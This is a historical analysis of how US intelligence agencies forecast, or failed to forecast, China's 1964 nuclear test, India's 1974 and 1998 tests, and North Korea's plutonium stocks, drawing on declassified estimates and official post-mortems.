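This purpose explains how the public forecast could be more accurate than the secret one. Rusk did not need to believe that a test was likely. If he spoke and nothing happened, the government would be slightly embarrassed, and his loose wording would limit even that. If he stayed silent and China tested, Asian governments might conclude that Washington had been surprised. Because the second outcome was much worse, it made sense to speak even if the chance of an early test was only one in four or five. His success is therefore weak evidence that the State Department had the better analysis. McCone's briefing in Europe is more impressive as a forecast, because he gave a range of dates and the test could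 have fallen outside it.

The preparation did let Washington respond quickly and calmly. On the day of the test, Johnson announced in the White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) that American detection systems had confirmed the explosion, as Rusk had promised they would. On 19 October, when McCone and other officials briefed congressional leaders, Rusk told them that a number of ambassadors had found his warning "very useful" in limiting the impact. This is weak evidence, because ambassadors tend to be polite to a secretary of state. But a State Department official also found "no panic" in East Asia outside Taiwan, and Burr thinks the earlier American efforts may have helped.

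Taiwan is an exception. Its pilots had flown over China's nuclear sites, and its leaders had discussed the program with American officials for at least a year, so they were very likely prepared for a test. Yet afterward President Chiang Kai-shek told the Americans that their explanations left him "unconsoled" and that no amount of talk could undo the psychological effect. Warning seems to have helped Taiwan, which feared being bombed, less than it helped governments whose main fear was confusion.

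The State Department had spent two years persuading other governments that a Chinese explosion would not matter very much, so it could not easily expect them to be outraged by the test. The Committee on Nuclear Weapons Capabilities' *Informal Minutes of the Seventh Meeting* (1964) record Thompson telling colleagues that Rusk was, by 27 October, disappointed at the "lack of opprobrium" abroad. The committee discussed a draft telegram meant to encourage criticism of the test.

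The statement gave American intelligence a reputation for foresight in the press. TIME's *Atomic Tests*, published soon afterwards, reported that the authorities had "predicted the blast weeks in advance". That was a fair description of what the public had heard, but the estimate of 26 August was still top secret.

### The flight that nobody needed

A week after Rusk's statement, the government turned down a chance to get a more exact date for the test. On 5 October, McCone showed Johnson, Rusk and two other senior advisers satellite photographs of Lop Nur and raised the possibility of sending a U-2 from Takhli, in Thailand. Photographs from the aircraft would show the last stages of construction more precisely, and analysts might use them to estimate when the test would take place.

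The flight would take the U-2 to the limit of its range, deep inside China, and pass over no other important target. McCone said he could not recommend it unless the date mattered a great deal to the president and Rusk. Rusk said it did not matter that much to him, and he disliked the route over Burma and India. The group agreed to consider flights over southern China instead.

A more accurate forecast of the test date would probably not have changed any American decision. On 15 September, Johnson's advisers had tentatively decided against attacking China's nuclear plants without provocation. They preferred to explore joint action with Moscow, but when national security adviser McGeorge Bundy raised this with Soviet ambassador Dobrynin ten days later, Dobrynin replied only that the Soviets took a nuclear China for granted. Rusk had already prepared the public, and officials had drafted a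 statement for the day of the test.

According to a CIA telegram of 8 October, the main reason for cancelling the mission was the risk of an incident in the month before the presidential election. Soviet forces had shot down a U-2 in 1960, causing a diplomatic crisis, and nobody in the White House would have wanted another in October 1964. The satellite pictures and Rusk's statement had also made the flight less important, according to the telegram, so the public warning reduced the government's interest in checking whether the warning was correct.

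### What a picture of a test site can settle

The photographs of Lop Nur were good evidence of where and how China would test, and of the earliest date the site could be ready. A country that plans to explode its device on a tower has to build the tower first, and analysts who know the pace of work can estimate when it will be finished. The site's purpose was harder to establish. The agencies had watched Lop Nur for years, but they were convinced it was a nuclear test site only when distinctive features appeared late in construction, namely the tower and the layout around it.

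Once a site is ready, photographs become less useful for predicting when a test will happen. A finished tower looks much the same whether the device will arrive next week or next year. The instruments that engineers install in the last few weeks may be inside bunkers, and the device may travel in an ordinary truck or aircraft. Photographs of Lop Nur also could not have shown that the bomb would contain uranium, or that the leadership had set a date.

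Although the photographs could not show whether China had the fissile material for a bomb, an expensive site nearing completion in a remote desert suggested that the Chinese government expected to have a device soon, and it was much better placed to know than any foreign analyst. McCone apparently drew that conclusion in September. The agencies could have drawn it in their joint estimate in August if they had let the photographs change their opinion of the material as well as the site.

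They hesitated partly because they had found no other working plant in the places they had photographed. The strength of that evidence depended on knowing exactly which places those were. On 17 October, the day after the test, McCone, the director of Central Intelligence, told Johnson that coverage was unsatisfactory around Chongqing and to the east along the Yangtze, so a reactor might be hidden there. The next evening he received information from the government's photographic interpretation centre in "sharp variance" with what his own staff had told him about the gap, so he still did not have a settled account of which parts of China had been photographed.

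## India: what informants, diplomats and foreign partners reported from 1972 to 1974

American agencies misjudged China's supply of bomb material in 1964. They had little doubt about India's supply, but they struggled to judge what Prime Minister Indira Gandhi meant to do with it.

On 14 May 1964, the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that India was already "in a position to begin nuclear weapons development", according to The Hindu. The bureau had noticed that India changed the fuel in the Canadian-supplied reactor at Trombay every six months. Fuel removed after a short time yields plutonium better suited to weapons, because fewer unwanted isotopes build up. In 1966, according to Richelson, the CIA had reports of Indian research meant to shorten the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022)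 reports that data from the Trombay reactor unsettled visiting Canadian inspectors in June 1968.

By February 1972 the reactor might have produced as much as 70 kilograms of plutonium. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought India had probably separated 50 to 60 kilograms of it, which the agencies later judged to be enough for 10 to 12 devices. Canada had no right to regular inspections. In a cable on the day of the test, Schneider quoted a 1972 opinion from Canada's nuclear regulator that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses.

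Satellite photographs of Trombay could not show whether Gandhi had ordered a test, so Washington depended on informants, diplomats and foreign scientists who knew the Indians.

### The reports of early 1972

In late 1971 and early 1972, several secret sources told American intelligence that India was about to test a nuclear device. On 6 January the State Department asked its embassy in New Delhi for an assessment. The department's own intelligence bureau finished its assessment first, on 14 January, in a note that the National Security Archive later published. Some sources expected a test that month, some expected one during 1972, and others reported only that the government had begun a program for a peaceful explosion.

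The bureau's analysts saw reasons for India to test, including domestic pressure and fear of China and Pakistan. They had "little doubt" that President Nixon's announcement of a visit to China had changed India's thinking, according to Rediff's *Nixon's tilt towards Pak, China led India to first nuclear test* (2011). But they considered the likely strategic effect of a test "negligible", since India was years away from being able to deter China.

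They also warned that the American government had given "relatively modest priority" to collecting intelligence on the subject, so a determined Indian effort to hide preparations "may well succeed". Officials should therefore have treated any later failure to see preparations as poor evidence that India was not making them. Over the next two years, American diplomats and their allies kept reporting that they had no evidence of a decision, and most readers would have found that reassuring.

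The embassy replied on 21 January. It thought a test in the coming weeks was unlikely but saw "straws" that pointed to an underground test later. For example, the Indian government had publicly acknowledged that it was working on how to test safely underground. One of the embassy's sources, apparently a CIA informant, had a connection with the prime minister's secretariat.

In April, the State Department described the winter's reports as striking for their "congruity, apparent reliability, and seeming credibility". Agreement between informants is strong evidence only if each learned the news separately, and with so much talk about the bomb in the capital, several people may have repeated the same story. The department refused Canada's request for details, although Canadian officials knew many of India's nuclear scientists and might have been able to check some of the claims.

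Every prediction that gave a date for a test was wrong. There were rumours of a test just before the elections of March 1971, then before Republic Day in January 1972, and later before a summit with Pakistan at Simla in June 1972. Each failure made the next rumour easier to dismiss. But if the historian Perkovich has dated India's decisions correctly, the informants may have heard about a real discussion and attached a false date to it.

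The State Department's intelligence bureau examined the question again in February, this time at length. In *Possibility of an Indian Nuclear Test* (Cline, 1972), sent to the director of Central Intelligence, the analysts thought it "entirely possible" that India had already built one or more devices. They could not rule out that India had prepared a test site without American knowledge. Yet they concluded that India was unlikely to decide to test in the next few months and might well not do so for several years.

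The analysts reached that conclusion because a weapons program would compete with urgent needs at home and put foreign aid at risk, and a test would have little military value until India had a missile that could reach China, which was years away. All of this was true, but it was an American assessment of India's interests. The analysts thought the status of a nuclear power was perhaps the strongest incentive to test, and India could gain that status without a missile.

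### What Canada, Britain and Japan believed

In March 1972 James Lorne Gray, president of the state company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, told American diplomats in Ottawa that Homi Sethna, chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a nuclear test. Gray had recently visited India and talked with Sethna. He thought "there was no chance" of a test while Sethna and Gandhi were in office, and that preparing one would take three to four years. He added that if India did decide to test, Sethna would "undoubtedly" head the project.

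This last remark undermines the rest of Gray's account. As the natural head of any secret project, Sethna would have told a foreign supplier that none existed, whether or not one did. Within a week the American science attaché, Miller Hudson, suggested in US Embassy Canada's *India's Nuclear Intentions on South Asia Situation* (1972) that Sethna combined "guile" with technical skill and could easily have misled Gray. But Sethna may have been sincere, since Perkovich dates the start of intensive work on the device to soon afterwards.

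Hudson had also talked to officials at Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board, the nuclear regulator. They estimated, based on India's ability to make weapon-grade plutonium, that a device was no more than a year away. They also said that a "blackout" of statistics on Indian plutonium production about 18 months earlier had led Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau to warn India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. The missing statistics were better evidence than Sethna's assurances, because Canada could notice their absence without trusting an Indian official.

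Officially, Canada had no evidence that India intended to test. In late March its embassy in Washington told the State Department that the Indians were "leaving their options open" and that it would be "impossible" for them to go ahead without giving some sign. The State Department's analysts had written in January that India could test without giving any sign. A lack of signs would therefore be reassuring if the Canadians were right, but would mean very little if the analysts were. Events mostly supported the analysts, because the few signs India gave were too faint for anyone to turn into a warning.

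The British, asked in April, also saw no evidence of a decision, though they agreed that India was able to test.

Only Ryohei Murata, a diplomat at the Japanese embassy, said plainly that India had decided to test a nuclear device. He was responding to a request from the State Department, which reported his answer on 23 June 1972. According to the department's *Japanese Views Regarding Indian Nuclear Plans* (1972), Murata said his government believed that "the Indians have decided to go ahead with a nuclear test", for prestige and as a warning to others. He said the test could come at any time and would take place in the Thar Desert in Rajasthan.

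Pokhran is in the Thar Desert. According to Perkovich, India's Atomic Energy Commission had started building components for the device only weeks before Murata's report.

American diplomats checked Murata's report within four days, and each check weakened it. US Mission Geneva's *Japanese-Pakistani Conversations Regarding Indian Nuclear Plans* (1972) described a Pakistani who had told Japanese officials where the test would be. The mission suspected that he had created the "stir" largely on his own account. US Embassy Tokyo's *Japanese View Regarding Indian Nuclear Plans* (1972) reported that the head of the Japanese foreign ministry's disarmament division was unsure whether India would test at all. Washington then discounted Murata's report because it did not represent the ministry's official view.

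The diplomats had good reasons for caution. If the Pakistani was Murata's source, which seems likely but is unproven, the report came from a country that had just lost a war to India and would gain from alarm about India. A large desert is also an obvious guess for a test site. But six weeks later the American agencies wrote that Pakistan's government had long been well informed about India's nuclear potential and "many of its plans", so a Pakistani source deserved more attention than the diplomats gave him.

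The checks also addressed the wrong point, because they established whether Japan's foreign ministry backed Murata, which has little to do with whether India was preparing a test. Murata had named a place that could be photographed repeatedly. Hardly any other report from these years gave analysts something they could check so easily without relying on another person's word.

### What the estimate of August 1972 called "roughly even"

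In their joint estimate, SNIE 31-72, issued on 3 August 1972, the agencies wrote that "the chances are roughly even that India will set off a nuclear device" during the next several years. The text is attached to a State Department briefing paper, *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (Sisco, 1972). The National Security Archive summarizes the estimate differently, as giving even odds that India had already decided to test.

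The agencies gave no odds on whether Gandhi had already decided. They did not know how much preliminary work India had done, or whether the government had ordered scientists to have a device ready. They believed India would never give up the option, so its choice at any moment was between "yes" and "not now". They thought the odds were high that India would test eventually.

| 1972 | How soon India could have a device | Whether India would test |
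|---|---|---|
| State Department analysts, February | Might already have one | Decision unlikely for months, perhaps years |
| Gray, March | Three to four years | "No chance" under Gandhi and Sethna |
| Canadian regulator's staff, March | A year at most | Ottawa saw no evidence of intent |
| Murata, June | Test possible at any time | Already decided |
| US embassy in New Delhi, July | Months after a decision | No evidence of a decision |
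| SNIE 31-72, August | A few days to a year after a decision | Even odds within several years |

The agencies correctly expected India to order and prepare the test in secret, carry it out underground and call it peaceful. They also corrected a weak point in the February paper, writing that losing Western aid would "inhibit but not decisively deter" India, partly because repayments on old loans already took more than half of the aid it received. Producing a few devices would cost only $10 million to $20 million a year, compared with India's atomic energy budget of $157 million.

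Still, even odds over several years were not a warning. The agencies admitted that few people needed to know of the decision, that security could be very tight, and that both the decision and the test could surprise the outside world.

Perkovich tentatively dates Gandhi's approval of the final preparations to September, the month after the estimate. Jacques Hymans, another scholar the Archive cites, suggests that after learning of Pakistan's decision in early 1972 to pursue a bomb, she may have wanted to show the great powers that India could do the same.

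If Perkovich is right, Gandhi probably made her nuclear decision in September, and American policy fell behind almost at once. On 21 September, State Department officials told British visitors that the odds of an Indian decision were about even and that they had "no firm intelligence" of a go-ahead. In early October, Assistant Secretary Joseph Sisco prepared the deputy secretary for a meeting on India. Sisco advised him not to dwell on India's intentions, because the agencies largely agreed about them, and to concentrate on influencing India "before a nuclear decision is made".

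The interagency study behind that meeting had gone to Kissinger on 1 September. It recommended that the United States do what it could to prevent or delay a test, but Kissinger left it sitting on his desk. Sisco also wanted to enlist the Soviet Union. Hungarian diplomatic papers show that Moscow did try to talk India out of testing before May 1974, so the Soviets evidently took the possibility of a test seriously.

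### An American scientist in Bombay

The next report came from John Pinajian, who represented the US Atomic Energy Commission in India and was not looking for a bomb. Pinajian, a scientist from the American nuclear laboratory at Oak Ridge, wanted to run an experiment at the Bhabha Atomic Research Center in Trombay. India's Atomic Energy Commission had approved the experiment, but the center's director, Raja Ramanna, kept refusing him access.

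Pinajian concluded from this and other signs that India "may well have decided" to test. The American consul in Bombay, David Bane, reported this conclusion in a cable of 4 April, *India's Nuclear Position* (US Consulate Bombay, 1973). Bane called Pinajian's view "subjective and impressionistic" but shared his suspicion that the Indians were afraid Pinajian would find out too much. Bane thought a test "in the not too distant future" would suit the Indian government politically.

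They were right to suspect Ramanna's centre, since he was playing a leading part in the nuclear explosive project. But the centre might have kept an American out simply because relations between India and the United States had been very bad since the war of 1971. Pinajian's exclusion was stronger evidence than general coolness towards Americans would have been, because another part of the same establishment had already approved his work.

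In May Pinajian did get into the centre, and another institute was helping him with his experiment. He noticed that the people responsible for experimental work were absent, and the consulate reported that too. Scientists can be away for many reasons, but others could follow up this lead by finding out who was missing and where they had gone.

Secretary of State William Rogers knew of the April report and asked for more information. The official review of July 1974 listed it among the evidence that analysts should have considered. Nobody seems to have connected it with Murata's report of the previous summer. Murata had named a site and claimed that India had decided to test, and Pinajian's observations came from inside the organization that would have to build the device. Neither man could prove his case, but they are unlikely to have shared a source, so together their reports justified a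 closer look at the Thar Desert.

### The embassy's forecast of January 1974

Four months before the test, the US embassy in New Delhi reviewed the question again in *India's Nuclear Intentions* (1974), a cable sent over Ambassador Daniel Patrick Moynihan's name. The embassy reported no sign that Indian policy had changed during the past year. It concluded that India's economic and international position made an early test less likely "than in recent years". Russell Jack Smith, the CIA's station chief, who had earlier run the agency's analysis, was one of the officials who approved the text.

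The embassy relied heavily on public statements. In November 1973 Gandhi had told Parliament that India was still studying the technology, economics and environmental effects of underground explosions, and could carry them out only after it had satisfactory answers. Perkovich dates her approval of the final preparations to 14 months before that statement. The embassy saw no reason to revise its belief that she opposed a test "emotionally and on economic grounds", although it admitted knowing little about any debate within the government.

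It also reported "virtually no rumors" in 1973 of an imminent explosion. The diplomats added, correctly, that this did not indicate what the government planned. Rumours had been plentiful in early 1972, when work on the components had barely started, but had died away by 1973, when the work must have been well advanced. This is probably because politicians and officials talk while they are still arguing about a decision, but afterwards the work passes to a small group of scientists under orders to keep quiet.

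The August 1972 estimate may have made the silence more convincing. An analyst who believed that India could test within a year of deciding would have concluded from the lack of a test in 1973 that Gandhi had not decided. But that timetable assumed India would use a cave, a tunnel or an old mine. The agencies had noted that drilling a vertical shaft would probably take more than a year, and India used one. The test came about 20 months after the approval, which Perkovich dates to September 1972.

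The embassy's main argument was economic. India was short of food, oil and money, and strikes were disrupting industry. In July 1972 the embassy had suggested that such a severe decline might tempt India's leaders to set off a nuclear explosion for the psychological lift. It now withdrew that idea, reasoning that people worried about jobs and prices would care less about national prestige and that Gandhi would be more inclined to oppose a test. The expense was a weak objection, because the agencies had thought a few devices would cost little.

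On 18 May 1974, the day of the explosion, the embassy sent Washington a cable headed "Why Now?" The embassy had no inside knowledge of the decision, but it suggested that the government had needed to offset the "gloom" at home. It had proposed a very similar explanation in 1972 and abandoned it in January.

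## India: what the official reviews found after the surprise

Six days after the explosion at Pokhran, Daniel Graham told the heads of the American intelligence agencies that he had asked for a post-mortem, an official review of why they had given no warning. Graham was deputy to William Colby, the director of Central Intelligence, and helped him oversee the agencies. The review, the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), was ready in July.

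Much of the review is still secret. The copy Richelson published in 2006 lacked the whole 15-page body and part of the executive summary. An appeals panel later released more, which the National Security Archive published in 2011, but censors had still removed large parts, including the main discussion of satellite photographs.

A leaked congressional report fills some of that gap. In 1975 a House committee under Otis Pike investigated the agencies, and its report quoted the post-mortem. The House voted in January 1976 to withhold the report until the White House had censored it, but the Village Voice printed most of it the next month. The complete text later appeared as the House Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992). The committee was highly critical of the agencies and probably chose quotations that supported its criticism, but its footnotes cite specific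 pages of the post-mortem and cover the photographs.

### Few reports and little follow-up

The reviewers blamed the surprise on the agencies giving India too low a priority and on poor communication between the people who collected intelligence and those who analysed it.

In 1972 the agencies picked up 26 reports that India would soon test a device, or could do so once its government decided to, but they picked up only two from August 1972 until the explosion in May 1974. They also produced less analysis from October 1972, about a month after Gandhi probably approved the final preparations.

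In the six months before the test, the agencies' regular publications carried one article on the subject. In it, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that India might already have a device. The agency had been reporting this since 1971, but only to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Few readers can have been alarmed, because the article's title said that India was unlikely to pursue a nuclear weapons program in the near term.

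Low priority may not fully explain the drop in reports. Indian officials probably also talked less once Gandhi had decided, and the figures don't show whether sources stopped talking or were not asked.

The reviewers found no "sense of urgency" in the agencies and thought this perhaps reflected policymakers' attitudes. President Nixon and Kissinger were occupied with Vietnam and relations with Moscow and Beijing, and cared little about the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1974 Colby included proliferation in a new list of key intelligence questions, but the CIA's own list of nuclear priorities did not mention India, and military attachés received no clear instructions.

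Nobody was clearly in charge of finding out what India intended. Each office may have assumed that the "other guy" was responsible for producing hard evidence. The instructions to collectors also concentrated on India's capability, which is easier to investigate than a prime minister's private plans. But the agencies had long been confident that India could build a device, so more information about this added little. The reviewers concluded that the instructions did not reflect the gaps in knowledge that the agencies had identified in their August 1972 estimate.

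The CIA also failed to investigate a report of 17 April 1974, a month before the test, that India might already have tried unsuccessfully to explode a device in the Rajasthan desert. Nor did it share the report with the other agencies. The story of a failed test was probably wrong, but the report pointed to the right desert, as the Japanese diplomat Murata had in 1972.

The most damaging finding was that analysts had asked the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, for particular pictures of India but never asked the National Photographic Interpretation Center to examine them. The possibility of a nuclear test was one of the reasons the agencies gave for photographing India in the two years before the explosion. After the explosion, analysts found the test site in photographs taken beforehand.

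### Were the odds really 60-40?

The reviewers also criticized the "waffling judgments" in the August 1972 estimate, which gave even odds that India would decide to test. They thought the odds should have been 60-40 in favour. They considered the estimate much less bold than an October 1965 estimate, in which the agencies predicted that India would probably detonate a device "within the next few years".

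Hindsight may have influenced this criticism. A single explosion is very weak evidence that 60 percent was a better estimate than 50, because the first estimate makes the explosion only 1.2 times as likely as the second does.

Even odds also look reasonable if the question was whether Gandhi had already decided, since her formal approval probably came a month later. The bolder 1965 estimate was not obviously better either, because the test came well after "the next few years".

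Colby defended the estimate. He thought the process behind it had "worked very well" and worried that its conclusions had been largely ignored. As head of the agencies he had an obvious interest in this view, but Pike's committee thought he had raised a fair question. Policymakers had read two estimates pointing to a possible Indian test, and they could have pressed India without waiting for firmer evidence.

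### Could better work have given warning?

The photographs are the best reason to think so. The shaft at Pokhran probably took more than a year to drill, and analysts recognized the site once they looked. If someone had combined Murata's report with the one from April 1974 and asked for the existing pictures of Rajasthan, interpreters would have had about a month to find the site.

Searching for the site before the test would have been harder than searching afterward, when analysts knew a site existed and had a much better idea of where to look. Beforehand, they would have had to search a large desert and tell a test shaft from a well or a mine. Censors have removed the passage that might show how distinctive the site looked.

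Human sources would have been hard to find because Gandhi kept the decision within a small circle, and the agencies would have needed an informant there or among the nuclear scientists. The final order might also have come very late, and a photograph of a finished shaft would not have shown the test date, just as photographs of the tower at Lop Nur had not.

In the spring of 1974, the agencies could probably have warned that India had a test site and might well use it within months, though they probably could not have predicted the date.

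The reviewers complained that the government had lost the chance to try diplomacy because it had no warning. Diplomacy might not have achieved much. In January 1972 the US embassy in New Delhi saw nothing that the United States or other countries could do to influence India's nuclear policy. An interagency study that September raised the concern that a highly visible American effort would make India test sooner. The White House needed no further intelligence to try the other steps the study proposed.

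### What the agencies changed

The reviewers recommended a "much higher priority" for intelligence on nuclear proliferation. They also wanted photo interpreters to examine the pictures that analysts had requested. In July 1974 Graham proposed an interagency committee to plan intelligence collection on the countries most likely to build a bomb next. By January 1975, officials could list at least nine actions in response to the review.

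Pike's committee described modest changes. The board of agency heads agreed to hold one committee meeting a year on proliferation. Teams of experts visited American embassies to explain why the subject mattered, and managers again encouraged analysts to talk to each other more.

In August 1974 the agencies also produced their first general estimate of nuclear proliferation since the 1960s. They thought India was likely to start a secret program to build a few weapons, though they were not sure it had decided to do so. India made no basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s. The agencies may have become too ready to expect a weapons program after missing the test.

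In October 1976 officials followed up on the recommendations and concluded in the Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community* that little had changed. The people who set the agencies' priorities still did not know how important senior policymakers considered proliferation. In a study for the Defense Department, John Deutch, a chemistry professor who later became director of Central Intelligence, had also questioned whether the agencies were giving the subject enough attention.

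### The preparations of 1995

By the end of 1995 the agencies were watching Pokhran closely. Burr (2013) published e-mails from that December in which American officials discussed satellite photographs of the site. The photographs showed people and trucks at one place and, at another, cables of the kind that carry measurements from a test shaft. The cables seemed to change shape between photographs, perhaps only because the satellite's angle had changed. The officials described the evidence as "clear as mud".

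US Ambassador Frank Wisner nevertheless showed one of the photographs to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned that a test would backfire. President Clinton then telephoned the prime minister, Narasimha Rao, who promised that India would act responsibly.

India did not test, and the reason is disputed. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) reports that many observers credited the American protest. Burr thinks Rao had authorized the preparations but was never going to go ahead with a test, partly because he was ambivalent about nuclear weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote similarly in January 1996 that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare for a test without authorizing one.

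Whichever view is right, the protest had a cost, because Wisner's photograph gave Indian officials some idea of what American satellites could see.

### The surprise of 1998

India carried out its next nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and again the agencies gave no warning. This time, evidence of India's intentions was public. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", and it took office in March. Its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had authorized test preparations in 1996, during an earlier term as prime minister that lasted less than two weeks. A few months after losing office, he had asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy took this to mean that he and his party would favour testing.

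American officials nevertheless found reasons to expect a delay. Indian leaders assured them that India would do nothing hasty and was reviewing its security policy. On 13 April, CIA analysts suggested that India was not about to change its nuclear policy. Specialists at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratory had argued in 1996 that the pressure to test came from politicians rather than scientists, because the scientists knew how limited India's technology was. According to Burr, this influential view contributed to the surprise.

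India also hid its work better than in 1995. Few ministers and officials knew of the plan, and the organizers avoided preparations that satellites could easily detect. Clark (2021) thinks they also used activity at the Chandipur missile range, more than a thousand miles away, to draw American attention from Pokhran. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the official inquiry, doubted a similar story. Burr writes that satellite images could still have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time.

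In an interview with Agence France-Presse, Richelson attributed the surprises of 1974 and 1998 partly to American failure and partly to successful Indian secrecy. Jeremiah, when asked about 1998, gave the two causes about equal weight.

### The Jeremiah panel

George Tenet, the director of Central Intelligence, gave Jeremiah ten days to investigate. The panel's report is classified, but Jeremiah described its main findings to reporters on 2 June. American officials had assumed that the BJP would behave like a Western party and drop a risky promise once in power. Satellites collected more pictures than people could examine, which left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". Nobody below the director and his deputy had the authority to coordinate the agencies.

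Shelby said that Jeremiah considered the weaknesses "chronic" and not confined to India (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Intelligence Committee Chairman Richard Shelby Comments on the Jeremiah Report*, 1998). Tenet admitted, "We did not get it right. Period" (*Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, 1998). He accepted all the recommendations, including consulting outside experts on a country and encouraging analysts to test unpopular hypotheses.

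Richelson calls the explanations of the two surprises "strikingly similar". In both cases, photographs went unexamined and nobody effectively coordinated the agencies. The main difference was that Nixon's White House had paid little attention to proliferation, whereas by 1998 it was one of the government's highest concerns. Even then, Pokhran evidently did not get enough attention. Jeremiah thought countries such as India needed to compete more evenly for intelligence resources with the "rogue states" that the agencies watched most closely.

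Some of his advice had been given before. Two official studies urged better coordination in 1996, and that October Congress passed a law creating a senior post for that purpose. According to Best, the Senate did not confirm the first person to hold it until May 1998, the month of the tests.

Reviews like these are good at establishing who received a report and whether anyone examined a photograph. They are less reliable at judging how much a mistake mattered, because governments usually order them only after a surprise. The agencies probably also left many photographs unexamined in years when India did not test, but nobody investigated those cases.

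Jeremiah acknowledged part of this difficulty. His panel put ten analysts and three support staff on the evidence for about five days, whereas only one analyst had regularly covered the subject before the tests. In retrospect, his team could piece together signs that something might be happening. But similar activity had taken place at Pokhran throughout the 1990s without a test, so an analyst at the time would have had to notice what was unusual about the last few days before the tests. Jeremiah believed American pressure had probably prevented a test in the mid-1990s, but he did not think even good intelligence would have stopped India in 1998.

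## North Korea: disputed estimates of plutonium and secret enrichment

In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, entered North Korea's main nuclear plants and took samples. American analysts never got inside China's Lanzhou plant, and Canada had no right to inspect India's reactor regularly. Outside governments therefore had better evidence about bomb material in North Korea than they ever had for China, yet from 1992 to 2006 they disagreed about how many bombs North Korea could make and whether it had made any.

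North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, promising to accept inspections and not to build nuclear weapons, but it delayed the inspections for more than six years. By then it had a second reactor at Yongbyon, which had started up in 1986, and a nearly finished reprocessing plant. On 4 May 1992 it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. It said it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, using a few damaged rods from the second reactor, and had recovered about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

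### What the samples showed

Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle purified plutonium. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, explains how laboratories could date the traces. Plutonium contains a little of the isotope plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 13.2 years. Americium therefore starts to build up in plutonium once workers have purified it. If a sample contains *x* grams of americium-241 and *y* grams of plutonium-241, the number of years since separation is:

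t = (1 / 0.053) × ln((x + y) / y)

About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 decays in one year, 10 percent in two and 15 percent in three. If North Korea had reprocessed fuel only once, all the traces should have been the same age. The laboratories found three ages, which suggested separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The operators had cleaned the glove boxes with solvents, which could have distorted the results by removing one element more easily than the other. The inspectors therefore also sampled nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and found the same kind of inconsistency.

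The waste also cast doubt on North Korea's account. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so separated plutonium and waste from the same rods should show the same share. They did not match, which implied that the operators had reprocessed other rods as well. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought such explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove boxes.

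The samples showed that North Korea had left out some plutonium, but not how much. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) said the missing plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms". Extra fuel from the old Soviet-supplied research reactor would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, while fuel from the newer reactor could have yielded several kilograms.

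Inspectors hoped to settle the matter by finding the rest of the waste. American satellite photographs taken over several years showed a two-storey building near the reprocessing plant, with trenches between them that might have held pipes. In later photographs only the upper storey was visible, because someone had piled earth around the lower one. Inspectors had visited the building in September 1992, before the IAEA received the photographs, and had seen only an ordinary one-storey building under military control. North Korea refused their request to return and take samples from the basement, saying that the site was military and objecting to the IAEA's use of another country's intelligence. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended that decision in June.

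### From missing plutonium to one or two bombs

To estimate how much plutonium was missing, American analysts looked for a time when North Korea could have removed a large amount of fuel from the reactor, and settled on a shutdown in 1989. Les Aspin, the defense secretary, said publicly that the shutdown had lasted 100 days, but another official later told Albright it was closer to 70.

Albright calculates how many bombs North Korea could have made after a shutdown of that length. The reactor held about 50 tonnes of uranium fuel. In 70 days the operators could have replaced roughly half of it using one unloading machine, or perhaps all of it using two. The share of plutonium-240 in the inspectors' samples indicated how long the fuel had been in use and therefore how much plutonium each tonne contained, about 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms. The 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel would have held 7 to 14 kilograms.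 Allowing for a 10 percent loss in reprocessing, North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms. A first weapon can require up to 10 kilograms, about half of which is lost or left over during manufacture, so this was enough for one bomb and perhaps two.

This was a reasonable upper limit, but nobody had seen the fuel leave the reactor. Albright warned that such estimates might be too high, because no analyst wanted to guess too low.

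In November 1993, US intelligence agencies produced their first National Intelligence Estimate on the North Korean program. According to Torrey Froscher, who had led the CIA's analysis of foreign nuclear programs, they reportedly saw a "better than even chance" that North Korea had already made one or two weapons (*North Korea's Nuclear Program*, 2019). *Dilemma Deepens Over N. Korea's Nuclear Status* (Deseret News, 1993) reported that the agencies' upper estimate was 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for two bombs "under optimum conditions". The agencies had also noticed craters near Yongbyon that might have come from testing conventional explosives for a bomb. But they had no photograph, intercepted message or informant's report of a weapon. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not find the data persuasive.

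The bureau had a good point, because having enough plutonium for a bomb is different from having a bomb, and officials often blurred the two. In 1993 the CIA concluded that North Korea had produced "enough plutonium" for one or two weapons, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. In December 2001 the agencies wrote that their judgment in the mid-1990s had been that North Korea had produced the weapons themselves. The Arms Control Association reported that the CIA went back to "enough plutonium" in January 2003, while the Defense Intelligence Agency still said that North Korea had made one or two weapons.

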